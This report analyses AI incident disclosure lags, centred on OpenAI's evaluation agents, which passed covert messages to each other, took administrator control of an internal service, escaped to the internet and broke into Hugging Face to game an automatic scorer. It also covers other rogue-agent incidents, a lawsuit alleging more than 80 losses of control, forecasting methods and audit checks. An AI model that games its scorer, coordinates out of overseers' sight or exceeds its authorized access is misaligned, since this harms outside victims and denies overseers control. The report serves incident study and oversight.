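Outsiders could not directly observe the espionage campaign. Anthropic detected it in mid-September 2025 and concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organizations. The company notified victims and authorities while it investigated, then published its account about two months after detection.

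### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on two models whose hacking skill OpenAI was testing. They copied four private code repositories and read some internal data. OpenAI gives most of the dates in the technical report it published on 26 August.

The behavior had begun in training runs two months earlier. On 12 May, agents started leaving each other messages on an internal software service, which OpenAI had not intended. On 26 May, agents reached the internet and wrote files to Hugging Face through other people's accounts. Around then, an internal team noticed some of the messages and some of the unauthorized internet access. OpenAI has no evidence connecting the agents' use of Hugging Face in May with the July break-in, but the research model behind most of the break-in had trained while agents could exchange messages and get online.

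On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to a hacking evaluation whose agents were communicating through the internal service. The on-call staff advised that OpenAI did not have to stop the run. The service crashed late on 4 July, and the next day responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. They shut the service down, reported the flaw to the software's maker on 6 July, and started a rebuilt version. OpenAI restarted its hacking evaluations on 7 July.

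Agents regained internet access on 8 July and got into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing its source. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Another alert on 19 July led OpenAI's responders to start shutting down the evaluation about five and a half hours later. They found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved. On 20 July Hugging Face confirmed that it was investigating some of the same credentials, and OpenAI told the public about the incident on 21 July.

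| Starting point | Date | Days to 21 July |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI connected its agents with the break-in | 20 July | 1 |
| Alert that led to the discovery | 19 July | 2 |
| Hugging Face announced the intrusion | 16 July | 5 |
| Break-in at Hugging Face began | 11 July | 10 |
| Responders found the internal service compromised | 5 July | 16 |
| First alert about related behavior | 27 June | 24 |
| A team noticed related behavior | About 26 May | About 56 |

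The lag is 10 days for a forecaster who wants to know how soon the public learns who was behind a break-in. It is 5 days for one who only wants to know how soon a break-in becomes public, because Hugging Face had already announced this one. An auditor who measures from the company's discovery date would record 1 day, or 2 if the alert counts as the discovery.

The 24 and 56 days measure how much warning OpenAI had before the break-in, not how long it took to disclose it. The earlier events were also incidents, with longer disclosure lags. OpenAI staff first described the May activity in public on 5 August, 71 days after agents reached the internet, and the detailed account came after 92 days. The takeover of the internal service was disclosed at most 61 days after it happened and 52 days after it was discovered.

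OpenAI might have kept quiet about these earlier events to avoid publicizing an unpatched flaw, which it reported to the software's maker within a day. Another possible reason is that the agents seem to have done little damage outside the company before July. But they had already used other people's Hugging Face accounts in May, so the matter was no longer purely internal. Even the longer of OpenAI's new reporting targets, twelve business days, would have expired on 11 June if counted from 26 May, a month before the break-in. A warning then might have helped Hugging Face prepare, though it's impossible to say whether it would have kept the agents out.

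#### Which day OpenAI discovered the problem

OpenAI dates its discovery to 19 and 20 July. California's attorney general has sued the company, and the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped.

OpenAI's own account suggests something in between. Its staff investigated the 27 June alert, correctly identified the evaluation that caused it, and judged it safe to continue. These responders knew that agents were passing messages through the internal service, but OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp this on 5 and 6 July. The company concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

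OpenAI disclosed the incident a day or two after officially discovering it and about eight weeks after staff first observed it. As in the CDC's 2014 bird flu accident, most of the delay came before anyone with the authority to disclose knew what had happened, so a deadline that starts when senior staff learn of an incident would not have shortened the delay.

Sources differ on some details of the discovery:

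- California says that, by OpenAI's own claim, the company became aware of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. In the technical report, OpenAI's own alert comes first and Hugging Face's information confirms the link.
- Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, writes that OpenAI saw models escaping in late May and let the evaluation run. The technical report places the decision not to stop an evaluation on 27 June, and the team's observation in May.
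- Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, says that OpenAI's employees were unaware of the break-in for several days. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, makes it a week, which fits the seven days from the end of the break-in on 13 July to 20 July.

These differences matter little for the lag from occurrence, but they matter more to an auditor because moving the discovery date from 20 July to 27 June would make the lag from discovery 24 days instead of 1. The earlier dates also depend on OpenAI's own records. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that OpenAI invited to investigate, examined only the events of 7 to 13 July.

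OpenAI probably would have found the break-in even if Hugging Face had not announced it. The alert of 19 July came from OpenAI's own systems, and the credentials its responders then found would have pointed them to Hugging Face. The announcement mainly made the link quicker to confirm. It also made the break-in public regardless of what OpenAI decided, so the case can't show how fast OpenAI would have disclosed an intrusion that nobody else had noticed.

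OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI made this judgment already knowing the signs of the incident. If it is right, better monitoring could shorten the lag more than any disclosure rule, as it could for data breaches that stay hidden for months.

OpenAI informed the European Commission before it informed the public, so if it made the connection only on 20 July, the Commission must have heard within about a day.

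### What came out after 21 July

The first disclosure named one victim. The fuller picture took four months to emerge, and it is probably still incomplete.

| Date | What became public | Days after 21 July |
|---|---|---|
| 29 July | Hugging Face's technical account of the break-in | 8 |
| 5 August | OpenAI staff described the agents' message board at a security conference and traced the activity back to May | 15 |
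| 26 August | OpenAI's technical report, and the analysis by METR and Redwood Research | 36 |
| 16 September | Six more incidents at OpenAI | 57 |
| 30 September | OpenAI said it had sent notices to 100 third parties | 71 |
| 16 November | California's lawsuit, with its allegation of more than 80 losses of control | 118 |

According to the August reports, the agents had entered other outside systems before Hugging Face. From 9 July, they had used an account at an organization that OpenAI does not name and had broken into an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal. Counted from 9 July, the lag to OpenAI's public disclosure is 12 days instead of 10.

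The reports also changed the explanation for the attack. According to Forlini, news coverage had commonly described it as an attempt to cheat on a test by finding the answers. METR and Redwood Research found that the agents could already produce the answers. The agents spent most of their effort getting the automatic scorer to accept those answers as honestly earned, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The two nonprofits counted about 1,200 agents that had exchanged messages and about 700 that took part in the attack. The public learned what had happened within 10 days but waited 46 days from the start of the break-in for a good account of why. Forlini notes that OpenAI still left out the exact instructions it had given the agents.

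OpenAI was also still containing the incident after the disclosure. It reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work with the family of research models involved, but it then found one more version, which it shut down on 29 July.

#### More incidents from old logs

OpenAI at first treated the Hugging Face break-in mainly as a security problem. It later concluded that the models had resorted to improper strategies to solve hard tasks, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. The company therefore searched for the same behavior in past training and evaluation runs, examining millions of records of what its models had done.

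Searches like this produce new reports of old incidents, as Becton Dickinson's review of its service records did. A forecaster who plotted OpenAI's incidents by disclosure date would see a surge in September 2026, but much of it could reflect a search that started that summer.

On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with reports on six cases of behavior it had observed "in the last six months". The lag from observation to public disclosure was therefore anywhere from days to about 184 days, and would average about three months if the observations were spread evenly over that period. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes them as the first reports under the new framework. Because all six were published on the same day, they are weaker evidence of typical disclosure speed than six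 separate disclosures would be. OpenAI was also introducing a process for reporting safety issues internally, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). That process might shorten delays like the one between May and July, when staff had noticed the behavior but the people in charge of incident response had not understood it.

Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that OpenAI said on 30 September it had sent incident notices to 100 third parties. The recipients included organizations whose security controls the models had bypassed and some whose online services the models may have disrupted. The notices count as disclosure to victims but not as public disclosure of 100 incidents, because several recipients may have been affected by the same incident, and the announcement gave a total without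 saying when each incident occurred.

Duball also lists unauthorized access by OpenAI's models to government websites in the US and Australia. The Australian target was a portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Duball does not date either intrusion, so the disclosure lag can't be calculated from the article. Both intrusions were public by 2 October, when it was published.

### California's lawsuit

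In September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and at the end of the month he served a subpoena on OpenAI. He sued on 16 November, about seven weeks later.

No court has yet ruled on the allegations in California's suit against OpenAI. The state accuses the company of misleading the public by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. It says OpenAI recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times" during testing. In its press release, the office wrote "at least 80", according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026).

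News reports disagree about how many of these incidents OpenAI disclosed. Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026) says that OpenAI never publicly disclosed the vast majority of at least 80 incidents, and that its public log lists 28. Mills (2026), in *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*, says that OpenAI disclosed none of them. That can't be right, because the count includes the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI had made public in July. In the opening paragraphs of its complaint, California states the total and accuses OpenAI of withholding details, but does not say that all of the incidents were secret.

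If all 28 logged events are among the 80, 52 incidents, or 65%, had not appeared in the log by mid-November. The share is higher if the log also contains other kinds of events. If, hypothetically, 10 of the 28 were not losses of control during testing, only 18 of the 80 would be public, leaving 78% undisclosed.

Neither percentage is an estimate of the share of incidents that will never be disclosed, because some of the missing incidents may be recent and the lawsuit could lead to the disclosure of others. It is also unknown how much the incidents vary in severity, since "lost control" could describe an agent that opened a forbidden web page as well as one that broke into a government database.

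Whether an incident counts as undisclosed also depends on the audience. OpenAI had sent 100 notices to third parties, so the victims of some of the 80 incidents may have known about them long before the public did. The attorney general's office had the total but says it didn't get the details. It accuses the company of answering its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of "a few dozen" external communications about selected incidents. The office had apparently received copies of only some of the 100 notices, unless OpenAI grouped several recipients in one message. The subpoenas may not have covered all of the notices, though.

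According to Focal News, the unnamed victims include a federal agency, a law enforcement agency, schools, small businesses, and city, state and foreign governments. In the complaint, California also describes attacks on foreign government databases of sensitive health information, which may refer to the Australian portal. Mills reports that agents gained access to personal data such as employee records in several of the incidents.

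OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He did not dispute the number in the remarks Mills quoted. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, Johnson (2026) reported that OpenAI was accused of obstructing the investigation. Johnson had asked the company for comment.

The figure of 80 became public because a state official had the power to demand it, much as the Texas A&M infection became public after an activist group requested records. This is a reason to expect more disclosures about developers under investigation than about their competitors, even if all have the same number of incidents.

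### Incidents at other developers

Much less is documented about other companies. Anthropic disclosed its three break-ins after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face. OpenAI's disclosure may have prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases or to publish ones it already knew of, but the order of events doesn't prove either. According to Mills, Google and Meta have also reported unexpected or uncontrolled behavior by their AI systems, but he gives no dates for it.

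Independent testers do not necessarily publish faster than companies. In July 2026, a Claude model submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute described the incident in October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) and said that no harm had resulted. The public therefore waited between two and four months. The institute had replayed the scenario to find out why the model behaved as it did, which may explain part of the wait.

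### Comparison with other industries

| Interval | AI cases | Other industries |
|---|---|---|
| Incident to public | Hugging Face break-in: 10 days, or 5 for the intrusion alone | Data breaches in California: median 102 days to a regulator report |
| Discovery to disclosure | Hugging Face: 1 or 2 days. Claude espionage: about 2 months. OpenAI's six cases: up to 6 months | Data breaches in California: median 44 days. BakerHostetler's clients: median 59 days |
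| First staff observation to public | OpenAI's May behavior: about 71 days | CDC bird flu sample: about 7 weeks. GM ignition switch: about 20 months to the regulator |
| Incident to regulator | Hugging Face: no more than 10 days | Canadian laboratory exposures: median 5 to 6 days |

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in much faster than US companies usually disclose data breaches, but the circumstances were unusual. OpenAI could search records of its own agents' actions, the victim had already announced the attack, and OpenAI did not have to read through millions of files to find out which customers to notify.

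The lags for incidents without a prominent victim look more like those for ordinary breaches. Claude's use for espionage took about two months to become public, OpenAI's May behavior about ten weeks, and its six September cases up to six months. None of these lags is as long as GM's or those of the slowest breaches. That may again be due to right truncation, because AI incidents of this kind are too recent to have had lags of several years.

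A rule that lists reportable events, like the one for reactor operators, might have covered agents taking administrator-level control of a company system. OpenAI would then have had a duty to report on 5 July, six days before the break-in at Hugging Face.

### How far these cases can be trusted

The eight rows in the first table are too few for percentiles, and six of them concern OpenAI. OpenAI may have had more incidents, disclosed a larger share of them, or faced more scrutiny from California and the press, but the available evidence doesn't establish which. A developer's absence from the table doesn't show that it has had no incidents.

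The table includes only incidents that became public. Users noticed one, a victim announced another, and a state official revealed the count of 80. The companies and the UK institute published the rest themselves, when they chose to. Incidents that happened entirely inside a company and harmed nobody outside it are the least likely to appear, though they may be the most numerous.

OpenAI supplied nearly all the dates for the Hugging Face case, and it has a legal interest in a late discovery date because California is suing it. But it also published the embarrassing signals from May and June, which makes its account more credible. For several other incidents, only a range of months is public, so forecasters should record the shortest and longest possible lags. The six September cases, for example, would have a lag of 0 to 184 days.

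## Forecasting AI incidents that may be disclosed late or never

Forecasters can usually check only whether a serious AI incident has become public, though they may want to know whether one will happen next year. An incident is less likely to become public than to happen, sometimes much less likely. In the invented example below, there is an 86% chance that at least one incident happens during the year and a 51% chance that the public knows of one by the end of it.

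*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes the analysis of AI incidents as nascent, although incident forecasting is established in other safety-critical fields. The method here therefore uses disclosure lags from older industries and adjusts them for AI.

### What the question is about

Suppose a forecasting site asks in January whether an AI agent will take control of a developer's internal systems during the year. On 31 December, the developer's security team may know that one did, but the public may not find out for another year, or ever.

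The *Question writing and submission guidelines* of Metaculus, a forecasting site, recommend a test from the psychologist Philip Tetlock: could a clairvoyant say definitively whether the event had happened? This question could pass, but the people who settle it have only public evidence. If they answer "no" on 31 December, they mean only that they have not heard of a case.

A developer deciding how much to spend on monitoring needs to estimate the probability that an incident will happen, whereas forecasters on a public site are predicting whether it will be known by the deadline.

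### Choosing reference classes

Disclosure lags determine F, the average share of eventually public incidents that are public by the deadline. If a question covers one year and closes on its last day, a January incident has almost twelve months to come out, while a December incident has no more than a few weeks. For a list of past lags, F is 1 minus the mean lag divided by 365 days, with any lag longer than 365 days counted as 365. If every incident took 73 days to come out, F would be 0.8, because only incidents from the last fifth of the year would miss the deadline.

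Four reference classes give very different values. The first three use lags from earlier sections.

| Reference class | F for a one-year question | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large US data breaches | About 0.52 | Companies hold the evidence and fear lawsuits | Much of the delay is in working out whose data leaked |
| Medical device reports | About 0.84 | Makers find old faults in their own records | Makers must report by law, and the FDA publishes the reports |
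| Canadian laboratory exposures | 0 | Incidents happen indoors, often with no outside victim | The public learns only of anonymous totals, in a later year |
| AI incidents of 2025 and 2026 | About 0.63 | They are the same kind of event | There are six cases, five of them from OpenAI |

The six AI cases had lags of 10, 61, 71, about 90, about 240 and about 335 days from occurrence. The two longest come from OpenAI's disclosures of 16 September 2026. Fried and Sabin report that models uploaded data and an image to public file-hosting sites in October and January without asking the user, although OpenAI said it had observed the behavior in the previous six months. The October upload became public 10 to 12 months after it happened. Incidents with much longer lags could not yet be in the record, so 0.63 is probably too high.

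Incidents that outsiders can see are reported sooner. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, used the AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from news reports. The median reporting delay for deepfakes after 2021 was one day, while the mean delay for 75 incidents with self-driving vehicles was 170 days. That mean puts F at 0.53 or higher, since capping the longest delays could only lower the mean. Forecasters can find more recent lags in the database's "Reporting Lag" view, according to its *Apps and Summaries*.

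#### Reasons to expect longer lags

An internal AI incident often has no outside victim to notice it, so disclosure depends on how the developer classifies it. OpenAI handled the Hugging Face break-in as a security incident and disclosed it a day after making the connection. It treated its models' unauthorized wiki edits as a research matter, according to SiliconANGLE, and outside researchers made that case public. Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known of it for weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

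Developers also miss incidents in their own records. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) collects several examples. OpenAI's monitors covered only 20% of samples in the training runs behind two of its reported cases. Anthropic's first scan missed one of four incidents in which its models had reached outside systems. The earliest known activity by such agents was in May 2026 until Transluce, an independent laboratory, used public traces to date it to March, and possibly to November 2025.

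OpenAI's new targets of six and twelve business days will help less than they seem to, because the incidents most likely to interest a forecaster could easily end up on a third, slower track. Fried and Sabin describe this track as generally for complex cases that involve third parties.

#### Reasons to expect shorter lags

Press attention has grown since July, and outsiders now have more ways to learn of incidents. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reports that six staff members of METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, are getting employee-like access to Anthropic's systems, though Anthropic can require redactions in what they publish. It also cites a report that the US Federal Trade Commission has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over security incidents.

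These changes affect the share of incidents that ever become public, as well as how quickly they do. METR's staff may reveal an incident that Anthropic would otherwise never have mentioned, and a subpoena can do the same.

### Weighting the classes

No single class fits well enough to use alone. The weights below are judgements, not measurements. They are meant for questions about incidents that harm an outsider and questions about incidents that stay inside the developer.

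| Reference class | F | Weight if there is an outside victim | Weight if there is none |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI incidents | 0.63 | 40% | 40% |
| Data breaches | 0.52 | 40% | 20% |
| Device reports | 0.84 | 20% | 10% |
| Laboratory exposures | 0 | 0% | 30% |
| Weighted F | | 0.63 | 0.44 |

The AI record gets no more than 40% of the weight because it contains only six cases. Device reports get little weight because no AI regulator publishes incident reports as the FDA does. Laboratory exposures count only when an AI incident has no outside victim, because those are the incidents they resemble.

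Moving 20 points of weight between two classes that are far apart gives a range for F. Moving them between breaches and device reports gives 0.56 to 0.69 for incidents with an outside victim. Moving them between the AI record and laboratory exposures gives 0.31 to 0.57 for incidents without one. The second range is wide because nobody has good data on incidents that no outsider saw.

### Calculating the chance

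The calculation needs two more numbers. Let λ be the average number of incidents of the relevant kind in the period, and π the share of them that will ever become public. On average, λ × π × F incidents will happen in the period and be public by the deadline. If incidents happen independently of each other, their number follows a Poisson distribution, which gives a chance of exp(−m) that none occurs when the average is m. So:

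**chance of at least one public case = 1 − exp(−λπF)**

With invented values of λ = 2, π = 0.6 and F = 0.6, the expected number of public cases is 2 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.72, and the chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−0.72), or 51%. If every incident became known at once, π and F would both be 1, and the chance would be 1 − exp(−2), or 86%.

The answer depends heavily on how the question is worded, even with the same inputs:

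| An incident counts if it | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| happens this year | 1 − exp(−2) | 86% |
| happens this year and ever becomes public | 1 − exp(−1.2) | 70% |
| happens this year and is public by 31 December | 1 − exp(−0.72) | 51% |
| becomes public this year, whenever it happened | 1 − exp(−1.2) | 70% |

The last row assumes that incidents arrive at a steady rate and that lags don't change. Disclosures of old incidents then offset new incidents that are still hidden, so the estimate doesn't depend on F. If incidents are becoming more frequent, the chance is lower than 70%, because the old incidents come from years with fewer of them. A search of old records raises the chance. OpenAI has said that reviewing its agents' activity logs will take months, according to Lemieux and Abouzeid, so some incidents from 2025 and 2026 will probably become public in 2027.

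#### Where λ and π come from

Forecasters usually estimate λ by counting past incidents, which makes it easy to correct twice for nondisclosure. A count of public incidents from several years ago already excludes cases that were never disclosed, so it estimates λπ, not λ. If the public record shows 1.2 incidents a year, the average for the formula is 1.2 × 0.6 = 0.72, as before. A forecaster who mistakenly multiplies by π again gets 0.43 and a chance of 35%.

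This also means forecasters can often answer questions about public incidents without π, the hardest input to estimate. They need it only if they start from an internal count or want the probability that an incident happens at all.

One way to estimate π is to list the steps an incident must pass. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) names six filters on the way into a public database:

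1. Someone can detect the harm.
2. Someone recognizes it as an AI failure.
3. A record of it survives.
4. The record reaches a person who reports it.
5. The database picks up the report.
6. The report fits the database's scope.

The pass rates of the filters multiply. If each filter passes 90% of incidents, 53% pass all six, and if each passes 80%, only 26% do. A question that accepts any credible news report skips the last two filters. If each of the other four passes 88% of incidents, about 60% pass all four, which is the π of 0.6 in the example. These calculations assume that the filters are independent, which is unlikely in practice. A dramatic failure of a consumer chatbot will pass nearly all the filters, while an odd entry in a training log may fail at the first.

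#### Which input matters most

The formula uses only the product of the three inputs, so doubling any one of them has the same effect. The input that matters most is therefore the one with the widest range of plausible values relative to its size. The ranges below are invented but realistic. Each row changes one input and keeps the others at their example values.

| Input | Low | High | Chance of a public case |
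|---|---|---|---|
| λ | 1 | 4 | 30% to 76% |
| π | 0.3 | 0.8 | 30% to 62% |
| F | 0.4 | 0.8 | 38% to 62% |

λ usually matters most because π and F can't exceed 1, while λ can be almost any number. λ depends mainly on how an incident is defined. California alleges more than 80 losses of control at OpenAI alone, but no known AI incident has come close to causing 50 deaths. A forecaster should decide what counts as an incident before refining a lag estimate.

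Disclosure lag makes the biggest difference when λπF, the average number of public cases, is near 1. If 20 incidents happen each year, that average is 7.2, and at least one public case is almost certain whatever the lag. If one incident happens every 50 years, the chance of a public case is tiny whatever the lag.

The 51% is slightly too high for two reasons. First, companies disclose incidents in batches, as OpenAI did with six cases on one day. If public cases always came in pairs, the chance of at least one would fall to 30%. Second, the inputs are uncertain, and averaging them before calculating the chance understates the probability of a year with no public cases. For incidents with no outside victim, for example, the weighted F of 0.44 gives 41%, with λπ still at 1.2. If the forecaster believes that one reference class is right for all of these incidents but doesn't know which, it is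 better to calculate the chance for each class and then average the results, which gives 37%.

### Writing a question that can be settled

Metaculus advises question writers to leave little room for discretion in how a question resolves, name authoritative sources with fallbacks, and make the title match the resolution criteria. Questions about AI incidents need particular care on four points.

A forecasting question should say whether an incident counts by the date it occurred or the date it was publicly disclosed. If it uses the occurrence date, it also needs a deadline for the evidence to become public.

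A forecasting question should also define the event and name the sources that count. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet about whether a restaurant would regularly sell cultured meat. By the end of 2021, it was unclear what "regularly" or "restaurant" meant, and the two sides needed an arbiter. "Loss of control" is at least as vague. Relying on official reports could exclude relevant incidents, because California defines critical safety incidents so narrowly that a question counting only those could settle as "no" in the year of the Hugging Face break-in.

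Lists kept by outsiders cover more, but they change. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* listed 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention, and METR continues to add more. A question that relies on such a list should set a date for checking it and allow time for new entries, because reports can take months to reach a database, as *Scheming in the wild* (2026) points out.

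A forecasting question can resolve "yes" as soon as the evidence appears, but it should not resolve "no" until late disclosures have had time to arrive. The next table applies the breach lags to the example, with λ = 2 and π = 0.6.

| Wait after the end of the year | F | Chance of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 46% |
| 6 months | 0.78 | 61% |
| 12 months | 0.88 | 65% |
| No limit | 1 | 70% |

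Six months is a sensible default wait, since the first six months add 15 points and the next six add only 4. A longer wait delays the feedback that forecasters need to improve. Because of the wait, questions that settle early will mostly settle as "yes", so nobody should calculate a success rate until the wait is over for the whole set.

Forecasting questions also need a rule for allegations and revised figures. In November 2026, the answer to whether OpenAI had lost control of its agents more than 50 times would have been "yes" based on California's complaint and "no" based on OpenAI's public log. A workable rule is to count a developer's admission, a court's finding or a regulator's final report, but not a complaint or an attacker's claim. For amounts, the latest figure on the settlement day should count. The federal register listed 500 victims of the Change Healthcare breach for three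 months, and a question settled on that first figure would have left out nearly all of the victims.

#### A question about $100 million in damage

Manifold, a play-money prediction market, has a question called *Will there be an AI loss of control incident*, which asks about damage of more than $100 million in 2026 and has traded at 25%. The incident must happen in 2026 and be "publicly documented by December 31, 2026". One commenter asked whether an incident from before the market opened would count if it came to light later, and was told that any incident in 2026 counts. That answer doesn't settle whether a 2026 incident that comes to light in 2027 would count.

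Suppose an AI agent corrupts a bank's records in November 2026. The bank announces an outage that month, identifies the agent as the cause in February and puts its losses at $140 million in April. Going by its title, the market should settle as "yes", but it would settle as "no". Late disclosure is a particular problem here because the incident, the AI system's role in it and the cost all have to become public.

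If the 25% price is a forecast for the whole year, it implies an average λπF of 0.29. If F is 0.6, the chance that such an incident happens in 2026 and eventually becomes public is about 38%. So the price could be right for the written criteria and still mislead someone who reads only the title.

A better version would be: "Will evidence public by 31 December 2027 show that an AI loss of control that began in 2026 caused more than $100 million in damage?" Its criteria could be:

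- The AI system took actions that neither its developer nor its user had authorized, and a person had not directed it to cause the harm.
- The system's first unauthorized action fell in 2026, in UTC.
- The damage figure comes from the affected organization's accounts or regulatory filings, a court's finding or a regulator's final report. Lawsuits and press estimates don't count.
- If sources disagree, the most recent one counts. If it gives a range, the midpoint counts.
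- The question can settle as "yes" at any time, but not as "no" before 31 December 2027.

The wait is a year instead of six months because the losses take time to add up.

#### A question about a count

The drug company Roche sponsored *How many total AI incidents and hazards* (2026), a question on Good Judgment Open, another forecasting site. It asked how many AI incidents and hazards involving healthcare would "occur" from February to May 2026, according to the OECD, an intergovernmental organization that tracks them. The answer would be the total on the OECD's chart once data for May were available. The question listed totals of 59 for the same months of 2024 and 103 for 2025.

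The 2025 figure was already more than eight months old when the question opened in February 2026, while the 2026 figure would be new. If the OECD adds cases to past months as reports arrive, the two aren't comparable. Suppose the chart shows 104 cases for those months of 2026 on the first reading and eventually 116. The question would settle in the 75–104 range, to which forecasters gave 7%, rather than the 105–134 range, to which they gave 72.5%. They would lose points even though they had forecast the eventual total correctly.

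The word "occur" is also misleading, because the OECD's monitor relies heavily on news reports. A better version would be: "What total will the OECD's chart show on 30 September 2026 for healthcare incidents and hazards dated February to May 2026?" The background should give the 2025 total as it stood on 30 September 2025, from an archived copy of the chart. If the OECD changes its categories before 30 September 2026, the question should be resolved using the last archived copy with the old categories.

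### Why incident counts rise

The expected number of public incidents is λπF, so it can rise even when incidents don't become more frequent. Suppose 100 incidents happen every year (λ). In the first year, 40% will ever become public (π), and half of those do so by the deadline (F), so the count is 20. If better reporting then raises those shares to 50% and 70%, the count rises 75% to 35. The OECD's healthcare total also rose by 75% from 2024 to 2025. Some of that rise may reflect more incidents, since hospitals and drug companies were using more AI, but the total alone can't show how much.

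Wider searching for older incidents can look like a rise in new ones. The AI Incident Database added 109 entries from February to April 2026. Many describe older events, which Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, attributes partly to targeted searches of news from Southeastern Europe. Of the first 26 entries, only 8 describe events from February 2026 or later, while 8 date from January and 10 from 2024 or 2025. The share of recent events in the full batch may be higher, because the earliest entries could hardly include events from March or April. A chart by date of entry would still show a high count for spring, much of it due to wider searching. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that the database keeps updating its totals for past years, so a chart by date of occurrence would keep changing.

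Developers' own incident counts depend just as much on how thoroughly they monitor. A company that extends monitoring from 20% of its training samples to all of them should find about five times as many incidents, provided the monitored behavior is spread evenly across samples.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that public interest in AI raises the count of reported incidents, while individual failures get less media coverage as AI becomes routine, which lowers it. It suggests that the second effect is probably much larger, so incidents could be increasing even if the count stays flat.

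California requires companies testing self-driving cars to report every collision, which allows a rare check on incident counts. Abraham and colleagues compared those reports with the AI Incident Database from January 2019. The database recorded zero to four incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The two series were barely correlated (0.12), and shifting one by up to six months to allow for reporting delays did not produce a significant match. Here the selection of newsworthy cases distorted the counts more than lateness did, and correcting for F would not have fixed that.

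The simplest way for a forecaster to handle this is to compare periods at the same age, such as by using each quarter's count six months after the quarter ended. A forecaster can also divide counts by some measure of use. Abraham and colleagues found that raw counts for self-driving cars were flat while the rate per million miles seemed to fall, although the decline was not statistically significant. Few AI incidents come with such a denominator. The UK AI Security Institute's July tests are an exception. Agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, and a later test under the same conditions could show whether that rate had changed.

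The third is to break the series wherever reporting rules change. An obvious break for OpenAI is 16 September 2026, before which it had no set process for disclosing misaligned behavior. By mid-October it had disclosed that a model used someone else's test cryptocurrency without permission. Incidents like that may have gone unreported a year earlier, so counts from before and after the break should not go into one trend line.

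## Checking whether an AI developer's incident reports are timely and complete

An auditor who can see a developer's internal records can test its incident reports with the five checks below, in order. Journalists and most regulators lack those records, so they can only count the incidents that outsiders found and watch published reports for changes.

| Check | Record needed | What failure looks like |
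|---|---|---|
| Compare the stated discovery date with earlier alerts | Alert logs, tickets, on-call messages | A ticket about the same behavior from weeks before the stated date |
| Compute the share of incidents that outsiders found | The first notice of each incident, inside and outside the company | Outsiders often knew first |
| Compare serious reports with minor ones | The internal incident register | Serious incidents with few minor ones |
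| Follow each report for revisions | Dated copies of every version | Scope that keeps growing, or text that changes without a date |
| Sample logs for unreported cases | Closed tickets and complete activity logs | A reportable incident that the developer never reported |

### Discovery dates and earlier alerts

For each reported incident, the auditor searches the previous three months of alerts and tickets for the same accounts, systems, credentials or agents, and notes the earliest match. Automatic timestamps are better evidence than dates that someone typed into a form. OpenAI gave 20 July as its discovery date for the Hugging Face break-in, 23 days after the first related alert on 27 June.

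A gap between the first related ticket and the stated discovery date does not prove dishonesty. OpenAI's responders investigated the June alert and judged the run safe to continue, which may have been an honest mistake. The auditor should ask what the people who closed the ticket knew and whom they told. Repeated gaps are more suspicious. Suppose a developer with a 15-day deadline files ten reports, each 13 to 15 days after the stated discovery, and each incident has a related ticket from at least a week before that discovery. This resembles the pattern Lin and She found among listed companies with suspicious insider trading. The ticket check also works for private companies.

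If there are no tickets, the auditor still has to check whether the monitoring worked. OpenAI's systems failed to alert the researchers running the hacking evaluation to what the agents were doing, according to Forlini. Staff messages can provide the missing evidence, since people often discuss odd behavior before anyone opens a ticket.

### Incidents that outsiders found

An incident counts as found by outsiders if they noticed it before the developer opened its first ticket. If a developer's register lists 20 incidents that affected someone outside the company, and outsiders noticed 8 of them first, the share found by outsiders is 40%. The calculation should exclude incidents that no outsider could have seen. Adding 80 purely internal incidents would lower the share to 8% without any improvement in the developer's monitoring.

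The same records give a rough measure of what the monitoring misses. Suppose outsiders reported 14 of the 20 incidents, and the developer already had tickets for 6 of those 14. The developer had caught 43% of the 14 by itself. The rate could be higher or lower for incidents inside the company, because those leave different traces.

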